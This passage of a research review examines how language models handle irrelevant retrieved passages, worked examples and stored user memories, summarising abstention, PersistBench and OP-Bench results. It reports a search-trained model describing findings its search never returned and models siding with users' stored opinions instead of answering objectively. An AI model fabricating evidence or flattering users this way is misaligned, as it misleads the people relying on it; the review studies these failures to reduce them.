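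A prompt that makes abstention an explicit choice can nearly eliminate unsupported answers. Setiawan (2026), in *Prompt-Based Abstention Fails Under Misleading Context*, gave three small models five hard negatives and told them to abstain if the context was insufficient. They answered at most 3% of the time. Every reply had to include a field marked "answer" or "abstain", which may explain why these models did much better than GPT-4o had with Foo and colleagues' prompt. But when Setiawan edited one passage to support a wrong answer, the models answered 41.6% of the questions under the same instruction. They seem to have checked whether the passages contained an answer, and the instruction did not require them to check more than that.

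*RefusalBench* (Muhamed, Ribeiro and colleagues, 2025) tested over 30 models on deliberately flawed contexts. When given several documents, even the leading models of the time refused correctly in fewer than half of cases, and neither larger models nor longer reasoning did better. The flaws included much more than irrelevance, so this is a harder test than a search that finds nothing useful.

### When the search tool reports failure

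A system can also withhold useless passages and have the search tool report that it found nothing suitable. *Search Engines Never Say No* (2026) tested this on questions that the available documents couldn't answer. Claude Haiku and Qwen3-8B abstained 83.7% of the time on average when the tool gave a one-line explanation instead of passages, and 79.4% when it returned an empty list. When the tool returned the passages with a mild warning, they abstained only 29.2% of the time, less than 5 points more than with no warning. The mild warning is the closest of these conditions to an instruction about irrelevant material, because the useless text remains in the prompt with a sentence casting doubt on it.

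Stronger models reacted differently to the tool's refusal. Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Opus 5.5 tended to answer from memory, and Opus was no more likely than Sonnet to abstain. Search-R1, a model trained to use a search engine, almost never abstained. In 72% of its wrong attempts, its reasoning described a finding that the search had not returned, so a model can invent evidence even without distractors.

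### When to fall back and when to abstain

Which response is better depends on how likely the closed-book answer is to be right and how much a wrong one would cost. Suppose a right answer is worth 1, a wrong answer costs c, and an abstention is worth 0. If the closed-book answer is right with probability p, answering beats abstaining when

p − (1 − p)c > 0, or p > c / (1 + c)

If a wrong answer does as much harm as a right one does good, the model should answer when p, the probability that its answer is right, is above 50%. If a wrong answer does nine times as much harm, p must be above 90%.

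For a public fact such as who wrote *Romeo and Juliet*, p, the chance that the model answers correctly from memory, is close to 1, so refusing because the search returned pages about Marlowe is unhelpful. Fasolino's model was right 83.7% of the time on questions of this sort, so answering from memory would be worthwhile unless a wrong answer did more than five times as much harm as a right answer did good. Answering from memory is riskier for public facts that change, as with GPT-4o mini's outdated biography of Joe Biden.

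Suppose an employee asks how much notice the company must give to end its office lease, and the search returns leases for other buildings. The model never saw this lease in training. If it answered "ninety days", it would be guessing from what leases usually say or copying the figure from another building's lease, and the employee might act on it. Here p is low and a wrong answer could do serious harm, so the model should abstain. Questions about government policy can be similar, even though the documents are public. For example, GPT-4o's closed-book answers to Foo and colleagues' questions were acceptable only 24% of the time.

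Auditing is another reason to restrict a model to retrieved evidence. *Reasoning-Search-Augmented LLMs* (2026) notes that systems which must support every claim with evidence are easier to audit, but may answer fewer questions when retrieval fails. A law firm may accept fewer answers in exchange for easier auditing, even when the model could answer from its training.

An assistant that handles both kinds of question could be told that it may give closed-book answers about public facts if it labels them as such, but must abstain on questions about the company's own documents. None of these experiments tested this kind of instruction. Abstention also doesn't have to be the final reply to the user. *Toward Robust RALMs* (2024) points out that once a model says the documents lack the answer, the system can search again or ask the model to answer without them.

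## Whether models can disregard unhelpful worked examples

A retrieved worked example is harder for a model to disregard than an irrelevant fact, because it also shows a way of answering, which the model can copy without using any of the facts. If a search returns the lease for the wrong building, the model has to keep one wrong figure out of its answer. But suppose a support assistant is asked about a refund and retrieves an old reply about a late parcel, which opens with an apology and gives six numbered steps. The assistant could leave out everything about the parcel and still open with an apology and give six numbered steps.

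This makes "ignore it if it doesn't help" harder to apply. An example may have the wrong method and the right tone, or the reverse, and the instruction doesn't specify which part has to help. Compliance is also harder to check. A reader can check an answer for a wrong figure from the retrieved lease, but an answer with six steps might have had six steps without the example. To find out, the reader has to compare it with what the model writes when the example is removed.

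Examples also influence a model when they are wrong. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) advises developers to give every example exactly the same structure, because the model mimics the pattern. It cites earlier research in which even examples with random labels helped, although correct labels helped more. In preliminary tests for *CME-SpectrumBench* (2026), a benchmark of physics data, models sometimes repeated an example's answer instead of working out their own. The developers then made sure that the examples' answers differed from the right one, so a copied answer would be wrong.

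### Close matches that lower accuracy

Wang, Liang and colleagues (2025), in *From Harm to Help*, gave reasoning models worked examples that should have been close to ideal. For each test question, they retrieved the most similar problems from a collection of 114,000, along with detailed solutions by DeepSeek-R1. The test questions came from AIME 2025, an American school maths competition, and GPQA Diamond, a graduate-level science benchmark.

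All five models, the largest with 32 billion parameters, did worse with examples than without, and the losses grew with more examples. On AIME, one example lowered accuracy by roughly 6% to 16%, and three lowered it by up to 35%. On GPQA, one example lowered accuracy by 1% to 5%, and three lowered it by 4% to 8%. Unfamiliarity with the examples' style can't explain all of the losses, because two of the models were trained on DeepSeek-R1's solutions.

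Length may explain part of the loss in accuracy. The example solutions for AIME averaged over 6,000 tokens, and the models could handle up to 32,000. Three examples would take up about 20,000 of these, which leaves a reasoning model little room to work on a hard problem. The study has no comparison with neutral text of the same length. AIME 2025 also has only 30 problems, so each one is worth 3.3 percentage points of accuracy. The losses on GPQA are smaller but harder to attribute to a lack of space, since its examples were about half as long.

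### Eight digits and sixteen chairs

Wang and colleagues identify two kinds of failure. In the first, the model treats a similar-looking example as the same problem and copies its steps. Their main case is a question about numbers that contain the digits 1 to 8 and are divisible by 22.

Such a number must be divisible by both 2 and 11. Its last digit must therefore be even, and the sum of its digits in odd positions minus the sum of those in even positions must be a multiple of 11.

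The retrieved example also used the digits 1 to 8, but the task was to find two four-digit numbers with the smallest possible difference. Its solution split the digits into two groups that each add up to about 18. The model did the same with the new problem and concluded that the odd-position and even-position sums are both 18.

If the number uses each digit once, that conclusion happens to be true. Call the two sums O and E:

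O + E = 1 + 2 + … + 8 = 36

The difference O − E must then be even, so if it is a multiple of 11, it must be a multiple of 22. But four of these digits add up to at least 10 and at most 26, so the difference can't exceed 16 in either direction. It must therefore be 0, and both sums must be 18.

The model skipped this argument and took the 18 from a solution where it had a different purpose. According to Wang and colleagues, it also ignored the condition on the last digit. That omission would double the count. There are 8 ways to choose four digits that add up to 18, and each allows 4! × 4! = 576 arrangements, for a total of 4,608 numbers. Only half of them, 2,304, end in an even digit.

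A grader checking only for false statements would find nothing wrong with the copied step. Telling the model it could ignore the example might not have helped either, because the shared digits made the example look relevant.

In the second kind of failure, the example contains a useful idea and the model doesn't use it. One question involves 16 chairs in a row, where no occupied chair may have occupied chairs on both sides. The example, another seating problem, listed every pair of neighbours to turn its rule into explicit forbidden patterns. The same approach would have shown that the new rule forbids three occupied chairs in a row. The model didn't do this and assumed that no two occupied chairs could be adjacent, which is too strict. An instruction to ignore unhelpful examples can't fix this kind of error, and could make it more common if it led the model to attend less to examples in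 general.

To fix this, the researchers have the model compare the two problems, write down any ideas that carry over, and then solve the new problem without seeing the example's solution. A 7-billion-parameter model scored 48.0% on AIME with this method and 42.0% when it answered directly. Taking the most common of three direct answers gave 46.7%, so most of the gain may come from the extra computation.

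The prompt for the last step implies that the model may ignore the example and comparison: "You may use the example and comparison to guide your reasoning if helpful." But the example's solution is no longer in the prompt by then, and the researchers don't report a run without that sentence.

### Correct examples with altered inputs

*When Correct Demonstrations Hurt* tests whether a correct example can still lower a model's accuracy. In its sentiment task, the model reads 32 labelled sentences and then labels a new one as positive or negative. The researchers edited the examples and updated the labels to keep them correct. For instance, they changed "I can say" to "I can't say" in a sentence calling a film wonderful, and changed its label to negative. In the logic task, they added distracting facts to eight examples and shuffled the premises, but kept the reasoning and answers. The test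 questions stayed the same. The table gives accuracy as a percentage, and the last column shows results with every example altered.

| Task | Model | No examples | Original examples | Altered examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment | Llama-2-7B | 96.4 | 100.0 | 56.9 |
| Sentiment | Llama-3.1-8B | 98.2 | 98.9 | 66.0 |
| Sentiment | Qwen3.5-27B | 100.0 | 100.0 | 99.4 |
| Hard logic | Llama-3.1-8B | 57.8 − 4.8 = 53.0 | 57.8 | 51.9 |
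| Hard logic | Qwen2.5-14B | 56.5 | 74.5 | 67.6 |
| Hard logic | Qwen3.5-27B | 82.0 | 87.1 | 86.6 |

Llama-3.1-8B scored 53.0% on hard logic with no examples and 57.8% with the original examples. Altering the examples eliminated this gain.

The effect depends heavily on the task and the model. On sentiment, Llama-2-7B fell to little better than guessing between two labels, while the largest recent models barely changed. There was almost no effect on easy logic problems. On simple maths problems with irrelevant numbers added to the examples, Llama-2-7B fell from 79.0% to 69.6% and Llama-2-70B from 73.5% to 67.1%, but the 13B version improved slightly. Shi and colleagues had found this variation helpful.

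The researchers suggest that models learn a misleading rule from the edited sentences. If every example reverses the sentiment of its wording, the model may reverse the sentiment of ordinary sentences too. In the sentiment task, the models could reply only with a label, so they could not reason about whether the examples applied.

Plainly unrelated examples mostly hurt performance less. When the researchers replaced all the examples with neutral facts such as "The sun rises in the east", Llama-2-7B scored 85.6% and Llama-3.1-8B 95.1%. The same pattern holds for hard negatives among passages.

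Altered examples sometimes helped, so the models should not have ignored all of them. On hard logic, Qwen2.5-14B scored 11 points higher with altered examples than with none, and would have lost that gain by disregarding them. When the researchers edited the sentiment task's test sentences to match the altered examples, most models scored higher with those examples than with the originals. Llama-2-7B scored 88.7% with the altered examples and 48.0% with the originals. An example's usefulness therefore depends on the question, and checking whether the example is correct isn't enough to judge it.

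### What a theory of examples predicts

Tong, Zeng and Zhang (2026), in *Demonstrations, CoT, and Prompting*, conclude that models can learn to ignore irrelevant steps in worked reasoning. They trained versions of Llama 3.2 3B on addition problems with worked steps, and made Shakespeare 0%, 20% or 50% of the training text. The models still added well, though their accuracy fell slightly as the share of Shakespeare grew.

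This setting leaves out most of what makes retrieved examples difficult. The irrelevant text was in the training data, whereas a retrieved example arrives in the prompt with the question. A sonnet is also obviously unrelated to addition, while the example about two four-digit numbers looked like a good match. The experiment also didn't include an instruction to ignore irrelevant text.

Their main theorem on instructions is more relevant. It treats a prompt as evidence about which task the user wants. For a wrong task t and the right task t*, the odds are

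P(t | prompt) / P(t* | prompt) = A × B

where A depends on the instruction, the question and how common each task is, and B is a product with one factor for each example. If the examples consistently fit the right task, B shrinks exponentially as their number N grows, while A stays within a fixed limit. For large N, changing the instruction can then change the probability of an answer by at most 2βe^(−αN), where α and β are positive constants.

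Suppose, using invented numbers, that an instruction wrongly says "subtract" and makes subtraction 100 times as likely as addition. Each example, such as 1, 2 → 3, then multiplies the odds of addition by 10. After two examples the odds are even, and after four, addition is 100 times as likely as subtraction.

By analogy, permission to ignore examples might have less effect as the number of examples grows. This would fit the earlier maths experiment, where the instruction to ignore irrelevant information helped less with four worked examples than with one, although that instruction was about the problem, not the examples. But the theorem assumes that every example comes from the task the user wants, so it doesn't cover unhelpful examples. It also treats the instruction as a clue to the task, not as a rule about how much weight to give the examples.

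### Copied code

Code makes copying easier to see, because a wrong setting in an example can reappear word for word. *When LLMs Meet API Documentation* (2025) tested models on functions from less common Python libraries. For 133 functions in the Ivy library, the researchers made sure the documentation's example differed from the task, then compared the full documentation with a version without an example. The table shows the percentage of tasks solved.

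| Model | No documentation | Mismatched example | Example deleted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, 32B | 55.6 | 83.5 | 84.2 |
| GPT-4o mini | 43.6 | 78.9 | 82.7 |
| DSCoder | 40.6 | 69.2 | 79.7 |
| Qwen, 7B | 44.4 | 66.2 | 78.2 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | 57.9 | 85.0 | 83.5 |

Without the example, DSCoder solved 14 more tasks and the smaller Qwen model solved 16 more. For the two 32B models, the difference was one or two tasks, which could easily be chance. The last model in the table is a reasoning model, and its written reasoning showed it adapting the example to the task. This is more encouraging than what Wang and colleagues found, perhaps because a short code example is easier to adapt than a long solution to a competition problem.

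In one task, the correct answer needed the setting "SAME", but the documentation's example used "VALID". The larger Qwen model copied "VALID". When the researchers added four more examples, two with each setting, the model chose correctly. The extra examples showed that the setting could vary, which was unclear from a single example.

Examples were much more useful in the study's main experiments, where deleting them lowered the larger Qwen model's score from 79–90% to 56–84%, depending on the library. But those examples contained the solution to the task, so copying them was the right approach. A developer could remove poor examples before they reach the model, but would first have to identify them.

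Unrelated code examples may do little harm. In one comparison from *What Makes In-Context Examples Effective for Code Generation?* (2025), a 32B Qwen model scored 36.8% with retrieved examples, 16.8% with random ones and 15.2% with none. But adding more retrieved examples can make the results worse. *When More Retrieval Hurts* (2025) retrieved old code reviews to help a model write new ones, and got its best results with a single example. Results were often worse with three or five, which the researchers attribute to repetition and conflicting cues.

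### Testing the permission on its own

These experiments changed the examples, so they can't show the effect of telling a model it may ignore them. A brief search found no test that changes only that permission. Among the closest prompts, the one from Wu and colleagues combines the permission with labelled examples of relevant and irrelevant passages, and it was used to test passages rather than worked examples. *Precedent-Informed Reasoning* (2026) uses nearly the opposite wording, telling the model that it "can actively reference" the examples' solutions.

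A direct test would use the same five conditions as a test of passages, but with worked examples instead of passages and an instruction such as "You may ignore the example if it doesn't help." The unhelpful examples should resemble the task, because clearly unrelated ones may do too little harm to show whether the instruction reduces it.

The test should score copied style as well as correctness. *The Prompt Report* (2024), a survey of prompting methods, notes that instructions added to a prompt with examples may not improve correctness but can still guide writing style. To measure copying, the experimenter could write each example in two versions that differ only in one feature, such as whether the answer is a numbered list:

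copying = share of answers with the feature when the example has it − share when the example lacks it

Copying can be measured as how much more often a feature appears in answers when the worked example has it than when it doesn't. If 70% of answers are numbered lists after a numbered example and 25% are after a prose example, the difference is 45 percentage points. In code, the feature could be a setting such as "VALID". If telling the model that it may ignore irrelevant examples is effective, it would bring this difference close to zero for unhelpful examples and reduce wrong answers, while keeping the gain in accuracy from helpful ones.

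A different standard is needed when an example is supplied for its style. If a company wants its assistant to match the tone of old support replies, the assistant should copy the tone but not details such as a voucher code. The test should therefore score style and facts separately, and compare the general permission to ignore irrelevant material with a specific instruction such as "Match the tone of this reply, but don't use its facts."

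The number of examples should vary too, because the permission may lose its effect as examples accumulate. In *CME-SpectrumBench*, the examples fill about 100,000 tokens and the written instructions a few hundred at most, so one sentence of permission would be a tiny part of such a prompt. The test would also need more tasks than the 133 in the documentation study. At 80% accuracy, the standard error of a score on 133 tasks is about 3.5 points, and the permission may well change accuracy by less than that.

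## System prompts that say when to use stored memories

Retrieval systems usually choose worked examples that resemble the task. Stored memories are often given to the model without any such selection, so it relies mainly on the system prompt for guidance on using them.

### From conversations to a list of facts

An assistant builds its memory by picking facts out of past conversations. According to Pulipaka and colleagues, ChatGPT can do this after each turn, and Claude at the end of a session. The facts are short sentences such as "User lives in Portland, Oregon", and the assistant adds them as a list to the system prompt of later conversations.

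Most of a user's stored memories are irrelevant to most questions, because they cover many parts of the user's life and a question usually concerns one. A profile in PersistBench, the benchmark by Pulipaka and colleagues, describes a lead software engineer in Philadelphia who is learning the cello, collects old science fiction paperbacks and supports the Eagles. The engineer also thinks daily stand-up meetings are "micromanagement theater". The profile is paired with a question about what to include in a proposal for an engineering team's daily workflow.

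An instruction to ignore irrelevant memories clearly covers the cello and the paperbacks, which have nothing to do with the question. It less clearly covers the opinion about meetings, which is on the same subject as the question. But the question doesn't ask for a proposal that suits the user's taste, and a good answer would weigh the case for stand-up meetings fairly.

### Leakage, sycophancy and useful memories

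PersistBench distinguishes two kinds of memory misuse. In cross-domain leakage, a memory from one part of the user's life affects an answer about another part. For example, a user asks for visually stunning documentaries about the deep sea, and the model brings up the user's fear of deep water. In memory-induced sycophancy, the model sides with a stored belief when it should answer objectively. In one example, a prize-winning interior designer who despises practical fabrics asks for views on a junior colleague's plan to use one in a busy family room. Models tended to play down the plan and praise the designer's taste.

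The benchmark has 200 cases of each kind, plus the 100 control cases that need a memory for a good answer. Each case contains one question and a list of 4 to 16 memories, 10 on average. Most control cases need more than two memories, and 13 include other memories that closely resemble the right ones.

Another model, Kimi-K2-Thinking, judges the answers. For leakage and sycophancy, each tested model answers three times, and a single bad answer counts as a failure. For useful memories, the model answers once and fails if it misses any memory it needed. The table gives failure rates as percentages for seven of the 18 models, which date from 2024 and 2025.

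| Model | Leakage | Sycophancy | Useful memories missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 4.0 | 59.0 | 23.0 |
| GPT-4o | 13.0 | 88.0 | 53.0 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 17.5 | 82.0 | 55.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 18.0 | 87.5 | 2.0 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 59.0 | 96.0 | 59.0 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 59.5 | 100.0 | 4.0 |
| Grok 4 | 86.0 | 100.0 | 5.0 |
| Median of all 18 | 53.0 | 97.8 | 16.5 |

GPT-4o and Llama 3.3 rarely used irrelevant memories in their answers, but they also missed useful memories in more than half of the control cases, which is consistent with discounting all memories. Grok 4 and Gemini 3 Pro readily used both relevant and irrelevant memories. Claude Opus 4.5 came closest to selective use, with 18% leakage and only 2% of useful memories missed, but it still failed most of the sycophancy cases.

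Llama 4 Maverick did badly on all three sets, so the models differ in more than how much they rely on memories overall. Across the 18 models, those that leaked more tended to miss slightly fewer memories (a correlation of −0.38), but with so few models this could be chance. A model can evidently be good at using memories and fairly good at leaving them out, so a system prompt shouldn't have to sacrifice one for the other.

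Neither larger models nor longer reasoning reliably reduced leakage. The reasoning version of Kimi-K2 leaked less than the ordinary version (49.5% against 61.5%), but the reasoning version of Qwen3-235B leaked more (91% against 76%).

### Cases chosen because models fail them

Pulipaka and colleagues searched for cases that cause failures, so these rates don't estimate how often assistants misuse memories in everyday use. Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote a memory list and a question, then varied both. Three models answered each version, and a judge scored how badly they misused the memories. The search focused on the versions that scored worst. The researchers then tried the worst cases on three further models, which cut 875 leakage candidates to 251, and people removed unnatural ones.

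Pulipaka and colleagues accept that the leakage cases are deliberately hard, but argue that the sycophancy cases approximate the risk in real products. However, the search selected both sets of cases because they produced failures, so a median of 97.8% is hard to read as a forecast for real products in either case.

In a control experiment, the researchers took 50 questions from each set and replaced their memories with ones chosen at random from other cases. This gives a better idea of the effect of ordinary irrelevant memories, because it is closer to what happens when someone with a long list of memories asks about something new. Leakage fell to between 2% and 20%, depending on the model, and sycophancy to between 6% and 42%.

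Counting the worst of three answers also raises the rates. With one answer per question, the median rate is 28% for leakage and 87% for sycophancy. These figures compare more fairly with the 16.5% for missed memories, which also comes from single answers.

The judge is somewhat strict about leakage. In a check of 52 answers, it marked 25 as failures and a human annotator marked 20. For sycophancy the totals were almost equal. Some sycophancy also has nothing to do with memory, since five models still failed about 30% of those cases on average with no memories in the prompt. The true harm from the memories is the increase over that baseline. (The judge still saw the memories, so it may have counted some answers that agreed with them by coincidence.)

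Other studies also find that memories make models more sycophantic. *Recalling Too Well* tested three memory systems and found two to four times as much strict sycophancy on science questions with them as with the chat history instead. *MemSyco-Bench* (Xiang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reports that retrieved memories often lead a model to agree with the user at the expense of accuracy.

### Prompts modelled on three companies' assistants

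The main PersistBench results come from a system prompt based on ChatGPT's. Pulipaka and colleagues also wrote versions in the style of Gemini and Claude, leaving out instructions unrelated to the test. They ran all three prompts on five models, with 50 cases from each set. The table shows average failure rates as percentages.

| Style of prompt | Leakage | Sycophancy | Useful memories missed |
|---|---|---|---|
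| ChatGPT | 48.0 | 88.4 | 21.6 |
| Gemini | 45.2 | 87.2 | 20.4 |
| Claude | 49.2 | 89.6 | 23.6 |

The averages barely differ, but individual models varied more, and in different directions. Claude Sonnet 4.5 leaked in 38% of cases with the ChatGPT-style prompt and 50% with the Claude-style one, while Grok 4.1 Fast leaked in 74% and 64%, respectively. With 50 cases, these are differences of only six answers for Claude and five for Grok.

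The choice among these three general prompts made little difference. But the prompts are shortened imitations of deployed ones. The researchers chose them as typical instructions for an assistant and did not write them to control memory.

### Ignoring memories by default

To test that, Pulipaka and colleagues wrote a restrictive prompt and a permissive one. The restrictive prompt begins "Default: ignore all memories" and allows a memory only when it is "strictly necessary to answer correctly". The permissive prompt tells the model to personalise every response and adds that a personalised answer is always better than a generic one. The researchers compared both with the ChatGPT-style prompt on GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 3 Pro, Grok 4.1 Fast and Llama 4 Maverick, again with 50 cases from each set.

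The restrictive prompt reduced leakage and sycophancy but also suppressed useful memories. The permissive prompt did the opposite. In Pulipaka and colleagues' charts of the averages, both prompts lie on the Pareto frontier, meaning no other prompt they tried did better on both misuse and useful memory. The restrictive prompt therefore caused a good deal of blanket discounting, which the 400 misuse cases alone would not have shown.

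Some of the loss follows from the wording. The restrictive prompt forbids the model to personalise unless the user explicitly asks, and to mention anything about health from memory. Someone who can't eat gluten and asks for a restaurant needs that personalisation but probably won't think to ask for it. The prompt also makes an exception for strictly necessary memories, which conflicts with these rules, so the model has to decide which takes priority. The prompt tells it to leave the memory out if it is in doubt.

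Two longer prompts did better on leakage for the amount of useful memory they gave up. Both describe which memories to use:

- Claude Opus 4.5 wrote the rubric-informed prompt after reading the judge's scoring rules. It tells the model to work out what the question asks, sort the memories by relevance and use only the directly relevant ones. It also warns against applying the user's tastes to other people, such as a client or a friend.
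- GEPA, the automatic rewriting method that Lee and colleagues tried on distractors, produced the other prompt from examples of answers and the judge's comments on them. It separates memories that bear directly on the question from those that should affect only the tone and those to ignore. It also tells the model not to treat the user's beliefs as facts.

Of the two prompts, only the GEPA prompt reached the frontier for both sycophancy and leakage. It gives using dietary restrictions to choose restaurants as an example of good memory use, and recommending mounted animals for a lodge because the user believes taxidermy is honourable as an example of bad use. The second example covers a case that a relevance rule does not settle, in which a memory is on topic but is only an opinion.

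This is the best evidence in the study that a system prompt can make memory use more selective. However, the improvement came largely from GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. The other three models had high sycophancy rates with either prompt. A single model's rate on 50 cases also has a standard error of up to 7 points.

Both prompts drew on the judge's criteria, which makes it easier to score well with that judge than to please users. GEPA also learned from 20 cases in each set. If any of them were among the 50 test cases, its results would look better than they should.

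The restrictive prompt is an order with an exception, and the two longer ones are closer to the conditional instructions that developers use for retrieved passages. None of them simply permits the model to ignore memories. Each prompt also changes several rules at once, so the charts can't separate the effects of the relevance test, the warning about beliefs and the examples.

For comparison, the researchers tried filtering memories before the model saw them, keeping only those above a minimum similarity to the question. As they raised that minimum from 0 to 0.6, average leakage fell from 50% to zero and sycophancy from 88% to 14%. But useful memories were missed in 97% of cases, up from 20%.

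The tests may also overstate how well models use memories in a long chat. When the researchers put the control questions at the end of a conversation on the same topic, GPT-5.2 missed useful memories in 46% of cases, compared with 26% when the questions came alone. They suggest that the model relies less on its memories because the conversation supplies related information. Leakage and sycophancy changed little.

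### OP-Bench

Assistants that search their memories can still retrieve useless ones. *OP-Bench* (Hu, Long and colleagues, 2026) tests this with 1,700 questions about 20 users, whose memories came from long written conversations. Some questions are unrelated to anything the user cares about. Others are baits, which look related to the user but aren't about them, such as a keen cyclist asking who invented the bicycle. Further questions test whether the assistant is sycophantic or keeps giving the same personalised answer.

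Besides plain retrieval, Hu and colleagues tested three dedicated memory systems, Mem0, MemU and MEMOS. MemU and MEMOS also process the text they store, for instance by summarising memories or recording how events are connected. The table shows the results for GPT-4o mini, with higher scores being better. The last column gives results from LoCoMo, a separate test of how well a system recalls facts from earlier conversations.

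| Memory system | Wholly irrelevant questions | Bait questions | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 99.9 | 99.6 | – |
| Simple retrieval | 77.6 | 59.0 | 48.7 |
| Mem0 | 48.2 | 46.2 | 6.1 |
| MEMOS | 42.7 | 36.6 | 77.9 |
| MemU | 38.0 | 37.4 | 56.8 |

The near-perfect scores without memory are expected, since a model can't bring up personal details it doesn't have. The drop to 77.6 with simple retrieval is more informative. Even when questions were wholly unrelated to the stored memories, the memory systems returned many entries, most of them with low similarity to the question. Hu and colleagues also found that models attend more to the memories than to the question. The next section explains this kind of measurement.

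They conclude that more sophisticated memory systems tend to cause more unwanted personalisation. Better recall doesn't seem to explain this. Mem0 recalled very little on LoCoMo and still lost half of its score on irrelevant questions, while MEMOS recalled the most and did slightly better on those questions than MemU. The amount and kind of text each system gives the model may matter more than how accurately it recalls information. The other models reported showed a similar pattern. Gemini 2.5 Flash, for example, scored 69.0 on irrelevant questions with simple retrieval and 25.7 with MemU.

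Hu and colleagues then tried reranking and filtering the retrieved memories, or compressing them into less text. These methods only partly fixed the problem and often made personalisation worse where it was wanted. Even the best combinations stayed far below the score without memory. That target is demanding when the memories are irrelevant to the question, because reaching it would mean they had no visible effect. These methods changed the memories, not the instructions, but had the same trade-off as the restrictive prompt.

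### What people preferred

PersistBench and OP-Bench use a model to decide when a memory is out of place, whereas *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) asked the people the memories were about. The 87 participants used questions from their own ChatGPT histories, along with a profile of facts about themselves and recent events. For each question, the researchers retrieved nine memories and had GPT-5.2, Gemini 3.1 Pro or Claude Opus 5 write one answer with them and one without. Participants saw the two answers side by side, without being told which was which.

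The model wrote each answer with memories under one of three system prompts. The conservative prompt told the model to use a memory only if it would "meaningfully improve" the answer, and said that a generic answer was better than a forced one. The ordinary prompt told it to use memories where relevant and not to force unrelated ones in. The aggressive prompt told it to look for connections to the user in every question. The table gives the percentage of comparisons in which participants preferred each answer.

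| Prompt | Preferred the answer without memories | Preferred the answer with memories | About the same |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conservative | 40.6 | 43.3 | 16.1 |
| Ordinary | 41.9 | 38.7 | 19.4 |
| Aggressive | 49.3 | 34.6 | 16.2 |

People liked the answers with memories less as the prompt pushed harder for personalisation. The result for the aggressive prompt is fairly clear, but the 2.7-point lead for the conservative prompt is uncertain. If the 821 judgments were spread evenly over the three prompts, the standard error of that lead would be about 5.5 points, and probably more because each person judged several pairs.

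Even a reliable tie would be hard to interpret. If the conservative prompt had made the models ignore every memory, participants would have been choosing between two ordinary answers and would have split about evenly. But the split could also be even if the prompt led to some helpful uses of memory and some annoying ones. We would need separate results for questions that required a memory to distinguish the two cases.

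The study's two printed examples show why that matters. One user asked whether to watch "them" in one sitting or over a few evenings. A retrieved memory mentioned the Tom Holland Spider-Man films, so the answer with memories could suggest one film a night. The answer without memories had to ask what "them" meant. The user slightly preferred the answer with memories. Another user needed time to finish a presentation, and the model suggested a block from 12 to 2 because a memory said the user works best around noon. The memory seems relevant, but the user much preferred the generic schedule. Neither user gave a reason, and the answers also differed in length and layout.

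The model mattered at least as much as the prompt, and the same instruction can evidently lead models to use memory in quite different ways. Under the ordinary prompt, participants preferred the answer with memories more often for GPT-5.2 (44.1% to 34.9%) and Claude Opus 5 (48.1% to 36.5%). For Gemini 3.1 Pro, they preferred the answer without them (59.5% to 30.7%).

The researchers chose 15 of each person's 100 candidate pairs, favouring those in which memory had changed the answer most. In everyday use, memories would often change the answer less, so people would probably have weaker preferences. Preferences were also rather unstable. When ten participants judged the same pairs again three days later, they picked the same side as before 68% of the time.

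In this study, when people strongly preferred one answer in a pair, they chose the one with memories 45.0% of the time, but GPT-5.2, asked to predict their choices, picked it 67.2% of the time. A developer who adjusts a memory prompt using a model as the judge could therefore end up with more personalisation than users want.

### Sorting memories under headings

The layout of the memory list can help too. Hannoon, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Over-Personalization in LLMs via Structured Memory*, kept every memory in the prompt but grouped them under headings such as "Health" and "Schedule". In the simplest version, a separate model sorted the memories into eleven fixed categories. In the dynamic version, it could add new ones, such as "Family" for a note about the user's husband. A third version divided each category into subcategories.

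They tested the layouts on seven models with PersistBench. The dynamic version worked best and reduced leakage for every model, by "8.8% on average". This must mean percentage points. The four largest drops (69.0% to 55.0%, 80.0% to 66.5%, 58.5% to 48.0% and 51.0% to 41.0%) total 48 points, so even if the other three models had barely improved, the average over seven would be nearly 7 points. A relative fall of 8.8% from the average starting rate of 56.2% would be only about 5 points. An 8.8-point fall takes that average to about 47%, a relative reduction of roughly 16%.

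The share of control cases with missed useful memories fell from 23.3% to 20.7%, a change small enough to be chance. With the fixed categories, leakage fell by 5.7 points and missed memories rose slightly, to 24.4%. Dropping memories with a similarity below 0.5 cut leakage much further, to 24.4%, but raised missed memories to 71.3%.

Headings therefore made memory use modestly more selective without the main drawback of the restrictive prompt. They may make it easier to identify the notes under "Health" as mostly irrelevant to a question about work, even though they contain no instruction to ignore anything. Adding headings to the prompts that say how to use memories reduced leakage slightly further, so a developer could use both.

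Headings barely changed sycophancy, which stayed at around 95%. This is unsurprising because an opinion about stand-up meetings belongs under "Employment", and a question about an engineering team's workflow will direct the model to that heading. *Memadapter* (2026), which adds a step aimed at this problem, reduced sycophancy on PersistBench with the newer DeepSeek-V4-Flash, but its effect on useful memories depended on the memory system.

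Hannoon and colleagues also found that leakage could persist after sorting when the sorting model chose the wrong category, or when a memory in one category was obviously connected to another. Their lists had at most 16 memories, whereas an assistant that someone uses for years could collect hundreds, with many more that fit several categories.

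## What measurements inside the model show

A model told to ignore irrelevant material still processes it, because the material remains in the prompt. Anyone can inspect the internal calculations of an open model, so researchers can measure how an irrelevant passage affects them even when the answer stays the same.

A language model writes one token at a time. At each step it gives every token in its vocabulary a score, called a logit, and converts the scores into probabilities. For any two tokens a and b,

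P(a) / P(b) = e^(logit of a − logit of b)

so a lead of 1 makes a token about 2.7 times as probable as its rival, and a lead of 5 about 150 times.

Attention heads are the parts of the model that bring in information from earlier tokens. Each head gives every earlier token a weight and combines information from the tokens in proportion to those weights, which add up to 1. A model's attention to a passage is the total weight on the passage's tokens. Llama-3.1-8B, which several of the studies below use, has 1,024 heads across 32 layers, and each layer works on the output of the one before.

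### Words in the prompt become more probable

Language models are more likely to answer with a word just because it has appeared in the prompt. Niu, Yuan and colleagues (2025), in *Llama See, Llama Do*, call this contextual entrainment. They tested GPT-2 XL and four Llama models with up to 13 billion parameters by putting a short text before an unfinished factual statement. For a statement about the colour of a mango's flesh, the text might be a related fact (bananas are white inside), an unrelated one (the capital of Canada is Ottawa) or a single random word ("Promotion").

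In every case, the word from the added text became more probable, often by a factor of 10 to 100. These words typically started with a probability between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in 1,000, so most remained unlikely answers.

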